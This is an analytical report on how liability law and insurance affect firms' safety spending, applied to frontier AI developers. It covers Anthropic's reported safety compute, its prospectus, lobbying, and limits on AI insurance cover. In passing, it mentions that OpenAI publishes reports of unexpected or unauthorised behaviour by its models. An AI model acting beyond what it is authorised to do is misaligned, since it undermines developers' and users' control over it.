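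If the driller has to insure the whole risk at a fair price, drilling carelessly costs $50,000 in premiums, and drilling carefully costs $40,000 in premiums and precautions combined. Both are more than the well earns, so the driller gives up the well. A larger company that can take the same precautions for $10,000 would pay only $30,000, so it can drill the well at a profit. The well becomes safer because a different company drills it, even though the original driller never became more careful.

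The US Supreme Court, by contrast, narrowed parent companies' liability in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). The federal law on toxic waste sites makes polluters strictly liable for clean-ups. Some regional appeals courts had also made parent companies pay when they controlled a subsidiary, or merely could have controlled it. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting site itself. The ruling gave parents new protection in those regions but changed little where courts already used a narrow test.

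*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used this difference as a natural experiment. The data covered 6,953 parent companies, which owned 2.8 polluting plants each on average. The paper compared plants that had the same parent, or used the same chemicals, but were in different court regions. This largely rules out a recession, a new chemical or a change of management as the cause of any difference between the plants.

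In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. They made 15–17% fewer improvements to their production processes to reduce pollution, but their use of cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping, didn't change. Their output and employment didn't measurably change, so the extra waste seems to have come from weaker precautions rather than more production.

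The average clean-up at the most serious sites costs $43 million. Suppose a subsidiary has only $20 million, and new equipment would reduce the chance of needing such a clean-up by ten percentage points. If the parent has to pay the full bill, the equipment saves the group $4.3 million on average. If the parent is protected, the group can lose only the subsidiary's $20 million, so the equipment saves it only $2 million on average. A group that cared only about profit would pay $3 million for the equipment before the ruling but not after it.

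The 5–9% increase measures the effect of changing only one part of liability. The ruling didn't protect the subsidiaries themselves, and it mattered only if a subsidiary ran out of money. Consistent with this, Akey and Appel found that the increase in pollution came mainly from the subsidiaries least able to pay. Parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental debts also responded more strongly. So did companies whose executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price, as it can with stock options.

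These results fit the accident model better than the Jena experiment does. They come from real companies, and the companies that responded most were the ones for which the legal change mattered most. But Akey and Appel cite Shapira and Zingales, who argue that companies can be well aware of their legal liability for pollution and still not be deterred.

### Moving the danger to another company

A company can also respond to liability by splitting off its hazardous work into a separate company. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, argued that the risk of very large claims encourages big companies to do this, because they keep their assets if a small company does the work and goes bankrupt when the claims arrive. Their evidence was growth in the number of small companies in hazardous industries. Technology and changes in demand can also favour small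 companies, so this is weaker evidence of liability's effects than the Texas or Supreme Court studies.

Lee and Bansal examined 7,400 US businesses owned by the 67 largest American chemical groups, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. Only 6% did pollution-intensive work, and the worst polluters were overwhelmingly separated from the parent company by many layers of ownership. This could be a way to avoid liability, but a group might also end up with this structure by buying other companies and not reorganizing them.

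Training a frontier model costs so much that it would be hard to move to a small company, but a developer can much more easily shift responsibility for how people use the model. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability for catastrophic AI harm, says that developers use contracts to disclaim responsibility and push it onto smaller businesses that can barely test or fix the underlying model. This would resemble what Ringleb and Wiggins described, except that the large company would keep the dangerous technology and pass on only the legal risk. However, a developer's contract with a start-up doesn't bind a bystander who never signed it, so the bystander can still sue the developer.

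### Better products and abandoned products

Liability can also change what companies invent. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers that faced different liability costs. Companies with moderate costs did more research than those with low costs, but at very high levels, higher costs went with less research. Companies would produce this pattern if they redesigned a product when that was cheaper than being sued and abandoned it when it wasn't. The comparison can't fully establish that liability costs caused these differences, because companies with risky products may do more research for other reasons.

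In *How Does Product Liability Risk Affect Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo studied a sudden increase in liability. In the early 1990s, patients with faulty jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material for the implants. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials to companies that made permanent implants. Sales to implant makers were a tiny part of these suppliers' business, so they lost little by leaving the market. Patenting of new implants fell compared with patenting of other medical technologies, but research in the suppliers' own field didn't decline noticeably.

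Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells a general-purpose product to customers in many industries. If medical start-ups accounted for 1% of its revenue but half its expected lawsuits, it might stop serving them instead of making its model safer for medicine, and the public would lose useful products. But refusing to serve people who ask for help with dangerous biology is itself a safety measure. Whether withdrawal is good therefore depends on which uses the developer drops, and liability alone gives it no reason to keep uses that mostly benefit other people.

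*Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, by Galasso and Luo, examines how makers of CT scanners responded to news in 2009 that some American hospitals had given patients far too much radiation. The manufacturers patented more ways to reduce the dose and brought out more new products. Their customers wanted safer scanners, and their engineers knew roughly how to build them. However, the study measures the effect of public alarm rather than a change in liability law, so it is better evidence that developers will fix dangers their customers worry about than that lawsuits will make them fix other dangers.

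Hospitals offer a more direct test of liability. In the early 2000s, several US states capped the damages that malpractice victims could receive for losses such as pain and suffering. Zabinski and Black's *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* found that patient safety in those states gradually got worse compared with states that hadn't introduced caps. Doctors already had professional duties, reputations to protect and insurance against most claims, yet weaker liability still seems to have made care less safe. Because this took time, a study of a new AI law after only one year might miss its effects.

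### How businesses that use AI respond

Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, ran a randomised experiment about AI itself. In August 2019 they surveyed 1,245 American managers in healthcare, transport and retail, all at businesses with at least 50 employees. Every manager read a short introduction to AI. A control group then read about the need to think about safety, bias and privacy, with no mention of law. The others read about one of four kinds of law:

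- a proposed federal act that would make companies disclose how their AI systems affect safety and fairness
- the approach of their own industry's regulator
- existing law, including liability for using AI negligently
- California's data privacy law

Managers in the control and treatment groups then said how many business processes they would use AI for in the coming year. The average was 3.4. Reading about the proposed act reduced the number by about 0.55, or 16%. The reminder of existing law reduced it by about 0.62. Reading about the industry regulators' approaches had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

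Lee and colleagues interpret managers' response to existing law as a sign that they were unsure how it applied to AI. That would support the idea that unclear rules delay investment. But the experiment didn't compare clear rules with unclear ones, and a clear rule might also discourage managers from investing if it exposed them to lawsuits.

All four kinds of information made managers rate AI safety and accidents as more important, by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. This consistency makes the finding one of the more convincing results. The survey involved more than 90 comparisons between a treatment group and the control group, so one would expect four or five to look significant by chance. The four safety results aren't fully independent, since they share a control group, but they are less likely to be a fluke than an isolated finding about one industry.

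It is unclear whether managers would have spent more on safety, because the survey had no budget category for it. The six categories included research, hiring and computing, and a manager who planned to spend more on testing would have had to record it under one of the six. Managers' total AI budgets didn't clearly change. Those who read about the proposed act put three percentage points more of the budget into planning their AI strategy, and somewhat less into training employees.

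The survey, which took about seven minutes, also measured the managers' intentions rather than their behaviour, as Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* acknowledges. The paper adds that regulation might slow innovation among companies that use AI while encouraging companies that produce it to invest in neglected areas.

The survey is better evidence about developers' customers than about developers. If lawsuits make a hospital or a retailer nervous about AI, a developer can win its business by offering a safer model, as in Tsoy's account of everyday errors. But many managers may not see safety as something to demand from their supplier. When asked who was mainly responsible for ethical problems with AI at their company, 39% chose managers and only 21% chose the vendors of AI packages. The drop in planned adoption came mostly from businesses with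 less than $10 million in yearly revenue, so it might barely affect a developer that sells mainly to large companies.

### What carries over to frontier developers

In all these cases, the response to liability depended on the cheapest alternative available. Makers of CT scanners had a known fix that customers wanted. DuPont could leave the implant market. Players in the Strasbourg experiment who were going to lose everything anyway stopped trying. The effect of an AI law therefore depends both on how strict it is and on what developers could do instead of making their models safer.

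Leaving the business would be expensive for a frontier developer, because its whole value depends on building better models. That makes a DuPont-style exit from frontier AI unlikely, although a developer might still abandon particular uses. Alphabet could leave more easily than a start-up, since it has other businesses. If liability drove out only the developers with the most to lose in court, it could leave the field to companies with fewer assets, the reverse of what happened in Texas.

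The Texas improvement depended on larger, more careful companies being ready to take over. Insurance requirements might have a similar effect among small AI companies. These requirements can do less among the leading developers, because there are only a few and nobody knows whether the largest is the safest. Any gain there would have to come mostly from those developers changing their own behaviour.

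The pollution study is probably the closest match for how a developer's finances affect its response to changes in liability. Several frontier developers spend cash quickly and pay their staff partly in shares, much like the companies that reacted most strongly to the Supreme Court's ruling. The study also suggests that a company can cut back on safety without selling more of its product. Akey and Appel note that the costs of preventing ground pollution are often fixed. Much AI safety research is also a fixed cost, because a developer pays for it once, however many people use the model.

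Causation was much easier to prove in most of these studies than it would be with AI. In the Jena experiment, the computer identified who had caused each accident, and strict liability always made that player pay. For a player with 40 tokens, spending one token on safety reduced expected losses by 1.6 tokens. If victims had won only half their cases, the reduction would have been 0.8, less than the token spent, and a selfish player would have stopped paying. The US government can often identify who owned a toxic waste site and make that company pay without proving negligence. A person harmed by an AI system may have to prove what went wrong inside a developer's laboratory. Courts can order companies to hand over documents, so the Future of Life Institute overstates the problem when it calls this an impossible burden, but the difficulty does suggest that liability would change AI developers'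 behaviour less than it changed polluters'.

The pollution and hospital studies also concern dangers that people already understood. An engineer could improve a chemical process, and a surgeon could count the instruments before closing a wound. With frontier AI, society relies heavily on developers to discover the dangers. Ramakrishnan argues that this makes liability after the fact inadequate on its own, and in some respects perverse, because a developer's test results can help the people suing it.

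Another difference is that the Supreme Court and the states that introduced damage caps weakened liability that companies had faced for years, while frontier developers would be facing new liability. A plant can stop improving its equipment as soon as the incentive disappears, but a developer may need years to respond to a new incentive by finding a better way to control its models. The speed at which safety got worse in other industries may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly it would improve in AI.

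Even if liability reduced catastrophic risk, researchers might never see the effect in the accident record. Suppose five developers each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and a new law cuts it to 0.05%. Over ten years, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.05 without the law and 0.025 with it, so the actual count would probably be zero either way. By contrast, hospitals have enough preventable injuries to reveal a change, and chemical plants release measurable waste every year.

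Comparison groups are also hard to find. Akey and Appel could compare two plants with the same owner because the courts treated them differently. A frontier developer sells much the same model across the country, so if it improved the model because of a law in Illinois, people in Ohio would get the improvement too. Comparing developers instead of states would leave only a handful of companies, all of which watch the same lawsuits and hire from the same pool of researchers. The practical alternative is to study whether developers change what they put into safety, such as staff, computing power and weeks of testing, when their legal exposure changes.

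## What developers report spending on safety

Developers publish very few of the internal figures needed to track safety staff, computing power and testing time. The most useful comes from Anthropic, which estimated in September 2026 that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research between 13 and 20 July went to safety work.

### What the 6% measures

The estimate covers research only, so it leaves out the computing used to run Anthropic's Claude models for customers. Safety work includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company considers the figure conservative, because it counted computing as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally.

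Measuring safety spending by computing power also undercounts work done by people. Anthropic acknowledges that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). Suppose a developer spends $100 million on pay and $60 million on computing for its safety researchers, and $100 million on pay and $940 million on computing for its other researchers. Safety then gets 6% of the computing but 13% of the research budget.

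But 6% may be too high a figure for judging whether legal pressure protects outsiders. Alignment research also makes Claude more useful to paying customers, so Anthropic would do some of it even without the threat of lawsuits. The published share doesn't separate that research from work such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

Press reports disagree about what a second number, 12%, measures. Soni, Business Today and Infobae describe it as safety's share of the computing used for research that AI carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research computing. The first reading is much more likely, because Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives a range of 6 to 12% depending on the type of research,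 which makes sense only if both numbers measure safety. If so, safety must get less than 6% of the computing in the rest of Anthropic's research. For example, if AI-driven research used a quarter of the computing, only 4% of the rest would go to safety.

Anthropic hasn't given the 6% in dollars, but it can be roughly estimated. The research group Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of Anthropic's 2025 spending to research computing and $2.7 billion to serving customers, so research took about 60% of the two combined. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, reported that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026. If research still took 60% of the money and safety took 6% of that, safety computing cost more than $260 million in six months, or over $500 million a year. That would be roughly 1.6% of Anthropic's revenue. The estimate could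 easily be off by a factor of two, since it extrapolates from one week in July to half a year.

Data from a single week also can't show whether the share rose or fell when the law changed. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which would eventually make such comparisons possible. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. This may mean that competition is holding down Anthropic's safety share, although the remark also covers its other measurements, such as the amount of research done by AI.

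Anthropic intends to let outside evaluators monitor these figures. Their checks will matter more if investors or regulators start to judge developers by the share of spending they devote to safety, because a company could raise its share just by relabelling borderline projects as safety work.

### Other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published a comparable share. The public information about them is older and patchier.

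OpenAI promised a much larger share than 6%. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team. When he left, Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised 20%.

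Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the team would have received less computing power than the 20% figure suggested. The pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, 20% of the original amount would be 2% of the new total. OpenAI also left unclear whether the team would get 20% every year or 20% in all. The episode is good evidence that a public pledge doesn't guarantee spending, particularly when outsiders have no agreed way to check it.

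Staff numbers are just as scarce. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 16 people at the company were working on the long-term safety of very capable AI, down from about 30. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote the same month that their AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Growth rates are hard to interpret without the size of the team, and companies define "safety" differently. Meta and xAI appear to have released neither a headcount nor a budget.

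Some disclosures concern practices or failures rather than spending. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) invites companies to describe how they manage risks so that a panel of independent experts can evaluate them. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. Those reports may be more useful to the public than a budget, but a developer could report more incidents either because its models got worse or because it spent more on finding problems.

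### Safety costs that no budget records

Measures of computing or staff would miss some of the most expensive safety choices. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes a public exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had questioned the company's commitment to safety. Amodei's examples of costly decisions included delaying a model called Mythos, filtering biology requests very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

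Delaying a model's release could cost Anthropic more than all of its safety computing. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $5.6 billion a month. If a one-month delay cost it a tenth of that month's revenue, it would lose $560 million, about as much as a year of safety computing on the estimate above. A developer could therefore increase its safety share from 6% to 10% and still become less careful overall if it also started releasing models a month earlier.

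Amodei also listed a contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, the contribution would be worth $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, far more than any plausible safety budget. But it would make Anthropic's models safer only if the fund spent the money on safety.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic made its S-1 public on 26 October 2026, about a month after Reuters reviewed a draft. In the draft, the company called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). It said it had to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety. It didn't disclose how much it spent on safety research. US accounting rules require companies to report their total spending on research and development,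 but not how much of it goes to safety.

In the same draft, Anthropic said it believed that building reliable, trustworthy and secure AI was a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". This is consistent with uncertain returns, since a company can expect an investment to pay off without knowing how much. Anthropic also told investors that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. That month it released a new version of its Opus model, ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for slower development.

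Several statements in the filing describe ways unsafe models could cost Anthropic money. For example, it might discover a dangerous ability only after release and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). This risk gives a profit-seeking developer a reason to test before release even if nobody can sue. Two business customers also provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so a failure that upset either would be costly.

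Anthropic also warns that its positions on safety could provoke costly government retaliation. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico, says this could include investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that affect its staff. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow some military uses of its tools. A developer that sees a competitor punished for its safety positions may keep quiet about its own, even if it expects stricter safety laws eventually.

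### Why risk factors are so long

The 93 pages of risks are weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are. US rules require a company selling shares to explain what makes them a risky investment. If the company leaves something important out of the document, buyers can sue, and it has almost no defence even if the omission was an honest mistake. An unnecessary warning does the company very little harm. Courts are also more forgiving of an optimistic forecast that comes with specific warnings.

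Lawyers therefore warn about almost everything. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic even warns that it can't assure investors it will achieve its purpose of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) describes the document as fairly typical of its kind, though somewhat more extreme than most.

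The State of AI, a news site, argues that talking about existential risk used to carry little risk for Anthropic and even helped its brand, whereas the company can be held liable for what it says in a prospectus. That is a good reason to think the prospectus's warnings are not pure marketing. However, companies are mostly held liable for missing or misleading warnings, and seldom for exaggerated ones. Anthropic could include the same sentence about catastrophe whether its managers put the chance at one in ten or one in ten thousand.

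Risk factors are more informative when they describe actual events. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit in which investors accused Alphabet of describing data-security failures as only a possibility after it had already discovered one. Companies therefore have a reason to disclose important incidents instead of describing them only as things that could happen. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic's filing says that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool in 2025 to try to break into roughly 30 targets. Unlike a general warning about misuse, this incident shows that criminals and governments can get past the company's safeguards.

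Unlike lawyers, the people selling the shares have a reason to play down costs, because investors might pay less for a company that promised to sacrifice revenue for safety. thezvi reads Anthropic's S-1 as an effort to sound like a normal company, and concludes that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic may have left a safety budget out of the filing to avoid putting off investors, or because it considered the sum too small to report separately. Either way, the S-1 doesn't show whether legal risk led the company to spend more on safety.

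### Computing contracts and settlements

Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are far larger than its safety spending, but the reported totals for those commitments vary widely. thezvi and The New Republic cite different figures from The Wall Street Journal, with thezvi's coming from the newspaper's report on a draft prospectus. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* gives Reuters' total, and thezvi gives a much higher one after reading the October filing.

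| Reported total | Where it appears | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $450bn | The Wall Street Journal, via thezvi | Cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, mostly impossible to cancel |
| $475bn | The Wall Street Journal, via The New Republic | Agreements for computing capacity over the next decade, mostly impossible to cancel |
| $518bn | Reuters, via Eastern Eye | Cloud, computing and infrastructure commitments in the September draft |
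| About $800bn | thezvi | Computing commitments, with no breakdown by supplier |

Reuters' total is probably higher than the Journal's because it includes other infrastructure. The jump to $800 billion is harder to explain. Anthropic signed or amended several agreements with SpaceXAI between May and October, worth up to $120.5 billion in total, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Even if the September draft had left them out, they would account for less than half of the gap. The $450 billion figure is the best for judging how tightly the contracts bind Anthropic, because the Journal specified that most of those deals can't be cancelled.

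Anthropic's largest individual commitments are $111 billion to Google, at least $110 billion to Amazon and the SpaceXAI agreements. Payments to SpaceXAI should reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. Anthropic's safety computing costs roughly $500 million a year, which would cover about five days of payments to SpaceXAI at that rate.

This comparison exaggerates the conflict between computing and safety, because safety researchers will use some of the same computers. If research keeps taking 60% of Anthropic's computing and safety keeps taking 6% of that, safety would get about $16 billion of the $450 billion. But Anthropic could cut safety's share at any time to train a model faster.

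Anthropic could, for now, afford a much larger safety budget. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and its operations generated $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of the year. Its reported loss of more than $80 billion for those six months came mostly from accounting charges that arose as the company became more valuable. Spending more on safety would mainly divert scarce researchers and computers from improving its next model.

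In September 2025 Anthropic also agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to authors who had accused it of downloading pirated copies of their books. That is almost three times the estimated yearly cost of its safety computing, so legal exposure can be large enough for a developer to notice. But the authors knew which books Anthropic had copied, and copyright law sets damages per work. Victims of a cyberattack would have neither advantage. The settlement therefore gives developers a strong reason to buy books legally but almost no reason to test for dangerous abilities.

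### Lobbying and political spending

A developer can also reduce its legal risk by campaigning to change the law. A law that removed all liability could save the $200 billion developer in the accident model up to $169 million a year in precautions and damages. At that upper figure, a $20 million campaign with a 12% chance of success would have expected savings in the first year that cover its cost. Other developers would also benefit from the law, which gives companies a reason to share the cost of the campaign.

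AI developers spend little on lobbying compared with computing. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and Anthropic $720,000. Meta reported about $24 million, though that covers many subjects besides AI. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

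Brockman gave as an individual, so the donation isn't direct evidence of what OpenAI wants. The company's official positions have been mixed. It opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to give developers relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. But in May 2026 it endorsed Illinois's SB 315 (thezvi, *AI #168*). The bill's small fines may have made it easier to accept.

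Google told the White House in March 2025 that developers shouldn't be held liable when other people misuse their models, since they often can't see how customers use them. Google's position resembles the immunity Ball proposed, but without the audits. Anthropic said in 2024 that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill. So developers haven't all lobbied for the same rules, even though fewer lawsuits would save all of them money.

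Anthropic's record on federal override of state law is also mixed. In 2025, Amodei publicly opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the company endorsed California's SB 53. In 2026, however, it shared a draft bill with Congress, later leaked, that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin objected that some of the draft's language seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems, while its federal rules made it enormously hard for the government to block a developer's models itself. thezvi calls the draft a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that it was clearly better than passing nothing.

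A profit-seeking developer could have written such a bill, because replacing many state laws with a single federal one makes costs more predictable, and strict conditions on government intervention protect the developer from the order it should fear most. But a developer worried about catastrophe might also accept weaker state powers in exchange for federal safety duties that bind its rivals. The draft alone doesn't show which motive mattered more to Anthropic.

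In public statements, industry leaders disagree more clearly about new safety duties. In September 2026 Amodei called for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Ghaffary reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies could pace AI safely on their own, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted developers to rely on independent evaluators. President Trump rejected new rules and called fears about the technology a hoax. A developer that cared only about profit and expected Trump's view to prevail would have had little reason to prepare for a slowdown, even if its chief executive thought AI was dangerous.

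### How much society should spend

The economist Charles Jones tried to work out the right amount in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starting from what people already pay to avoid dying. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than US economic output per person in 2024, which was about $86,000. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 would justify spending more than 5% of output every year, if the money removed the risk.

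Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of the population. Many AI experts put the risk of catastrophe over the next decade at least that high.

Estimating how much risk the money would remove is harder. If safety research doesn't work, even a large risk justifies little spending on it. Jones uses a model to allow for this uncertainty and concludes that spending at least 1% of output a year can be justified, even if people care nothing about future generations. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that nobody knows how to reduce it, would reach a much lower number.

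One percent of US output is about $300 billion a year. If five frontier developers each spent $500 million a year on safety computing, their total of $2.5 billion would be less than 1% of that $300 billion. Staff, security and delayed releases would add to the total, but even ten times as much would be only $25 billion. Part of the gap may be due to a shortage of good projects, since the field couldn't usefully spend $300 billion next year.

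Liability couldn't close the gap by itself either. Jones's figure is what safety is worth to everyone who might die, but a developer can't lose more than it owns. Spending $300 billion a year would exceed the value of the $200 billion developer within nine months, so governments would have to pay for most of it.

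## What insurers will cover and at what price

A developer can't lose more than it owns, but it can pay a yearly premium for insurance that covers larger losses. If the premium falls when the developer takes more care, safety work saves money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Insurance could therefore make up for some of liability's weaknesses if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones.

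### From a remote loss to a yearly bill

Suppose an accident would cost $20 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year if a developer spends nothing on safety. As in the earlier accident model, each $69 million of yearly safety spending halves that chance, and the developer is certain to be liable. The table shows what a developer that cared only about profit would spend on safety each year.

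| Insurance | Developer worth $200bn | Developer worth $5bn |
|---|---|---|
| None | $69m | $0 |
| Full cover, premium falls as safety improves | $69m | $69m |
| Full cover, premium depends only on revenue | $0 | $0 |

Without insurance, the smaller developer can lose only $5 billion, so its first dollar of safety spending saves it 50 cents. A fair premium for the whole loss would be $200 million a year with no safety work, or $100 million if the developer spent $69 million on safety, so an insured developer would do the safety work. But the developer wouldn't choose to buy the policy, because its expected losses without insurance are only $50 million a year. The law would have to require insurance, as Texas did for oil and gas drillers.

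The bottom row shows moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. The larger developer can afford the damages, so it would have been careful without insurance, but it stops spending on safety once the insurer pays for accidents and charges the same premium however careful it is.

Insurers have other ways to limit moral hazard. They can make the client pay the first part of each loss, inspect its work, refuse to cover it unless it takes certain precautions, or reject a claim if the client was grossly negligent. Trout cites a US study of drivers who let insurers monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and monitoring made them 30% safer still. However, insurers can learn which habits cause car crashes because crashes are common, and AI catastrophes are too rare for insurers to learn their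 causes this way.

Insurance also depends on liability. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI as *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) criticise the state's advisers for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. If victims can't win in court, a liability insurer has no claims to pay and no reason to ask for precautions.

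### What developers can buy

Most of the AI risk that insurers now carry comes from ordinary business policies that don't mention AI. The broker Aon puts this "silent" share at more than 90% of insured AI risk, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. Trout found that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from false output or copyright violations. But these policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which leaves out many of the worst scenarios.

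Insurers are also preparing to exclude AI more broadly. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering more for AI agents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, and cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers with permission to exclude AI might not do so, and AIG says it adopts Verisk's forms automatically. Marsh, the largest broker, has told insurers that if they impose AI exclusions, it will advise clients to look elsewhere.

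These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they could affect developers too. A hospital that lost its cover might buy less AI, or ask the developer to accept more of the liability.

Specialist insurers offer explicit cover for AI, but only in limited amounts. Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million, and CSIS puts the highest limits in this market at $25–50 million per client. Newer companies, including Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), are competing for the same business.

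OpenAI has bought more than that, with up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 report in the Financial Times. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the amount was in dispute, but CSIS was still using the figure in 2026.

The sums involved differ enormously:

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $50m | Munich Re's highest limit for AI errors |
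| Up to $300m | OpenAI's reported cover in 2025 |
| $1.5bn | Anthropic's copyright settlement |
| About $20bn | The most that any company could insure commercially, by Trout's estimate |
| Tens or hundreds of billions | Potential liabilities of the biggest AI companies, according to insurers that specialise in AI |
| About $1.1tn | Spare capital behind all US property and casualty insurance |

Insurers that specialise in AI profit when developers and their customers are worried, so their estimate of potential liabilities is partly a sales pitch. Potential liabilities also exceed expected losses, because many plaintiffs will lose or settle for less. The chief executive of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, told the Journal that the biggest developers want billions of dollars of cover and that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The shortage is clear even without the insurers' estimate,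 since Anthropic's settlement alone was five times OpenAI's reported cover.

Anthropic plausibly warns that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A $1 trillion AI disaster would use up nearly all of the industry's $1.1 trillion of spare capital, which also has to support an estimated $30–45 trillion of promises to homeowners, drivers and businesses. Anthropic also says in its S-1 that it may be unable to get some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all, according to National Law Review.

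Insurers told Trout that a policy covering AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6–10% of its limit each year, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance. A $300 million policy would then cost $18–30 million a year. If every payout were for the full limit, a 10% premium would break even with one payout every ten years. The price probably reflects insurers' uncertainty more than a belief that disasters will be that common. Trout expects that insurers wouldn't offer cover much above $500 million.

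### Self-insurance, captives and a government backstop

A developer that can't buy enough insurance can set aside its own money. OpenAI considered using some of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic was already using its own funds to help pay the copyright settlement.

Large companies often insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company that they own. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites Google and Microsoft as companies that already have captives. A captive can make payments more orderly, but the parent still pays the claims with its own money. The parent therefore keeps its incentive to prevent losses it can afford, which avoids moral hazard. But a captive doesn't add an outside inspector or give the parent a new reason to prevent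 losses larger than its assets.

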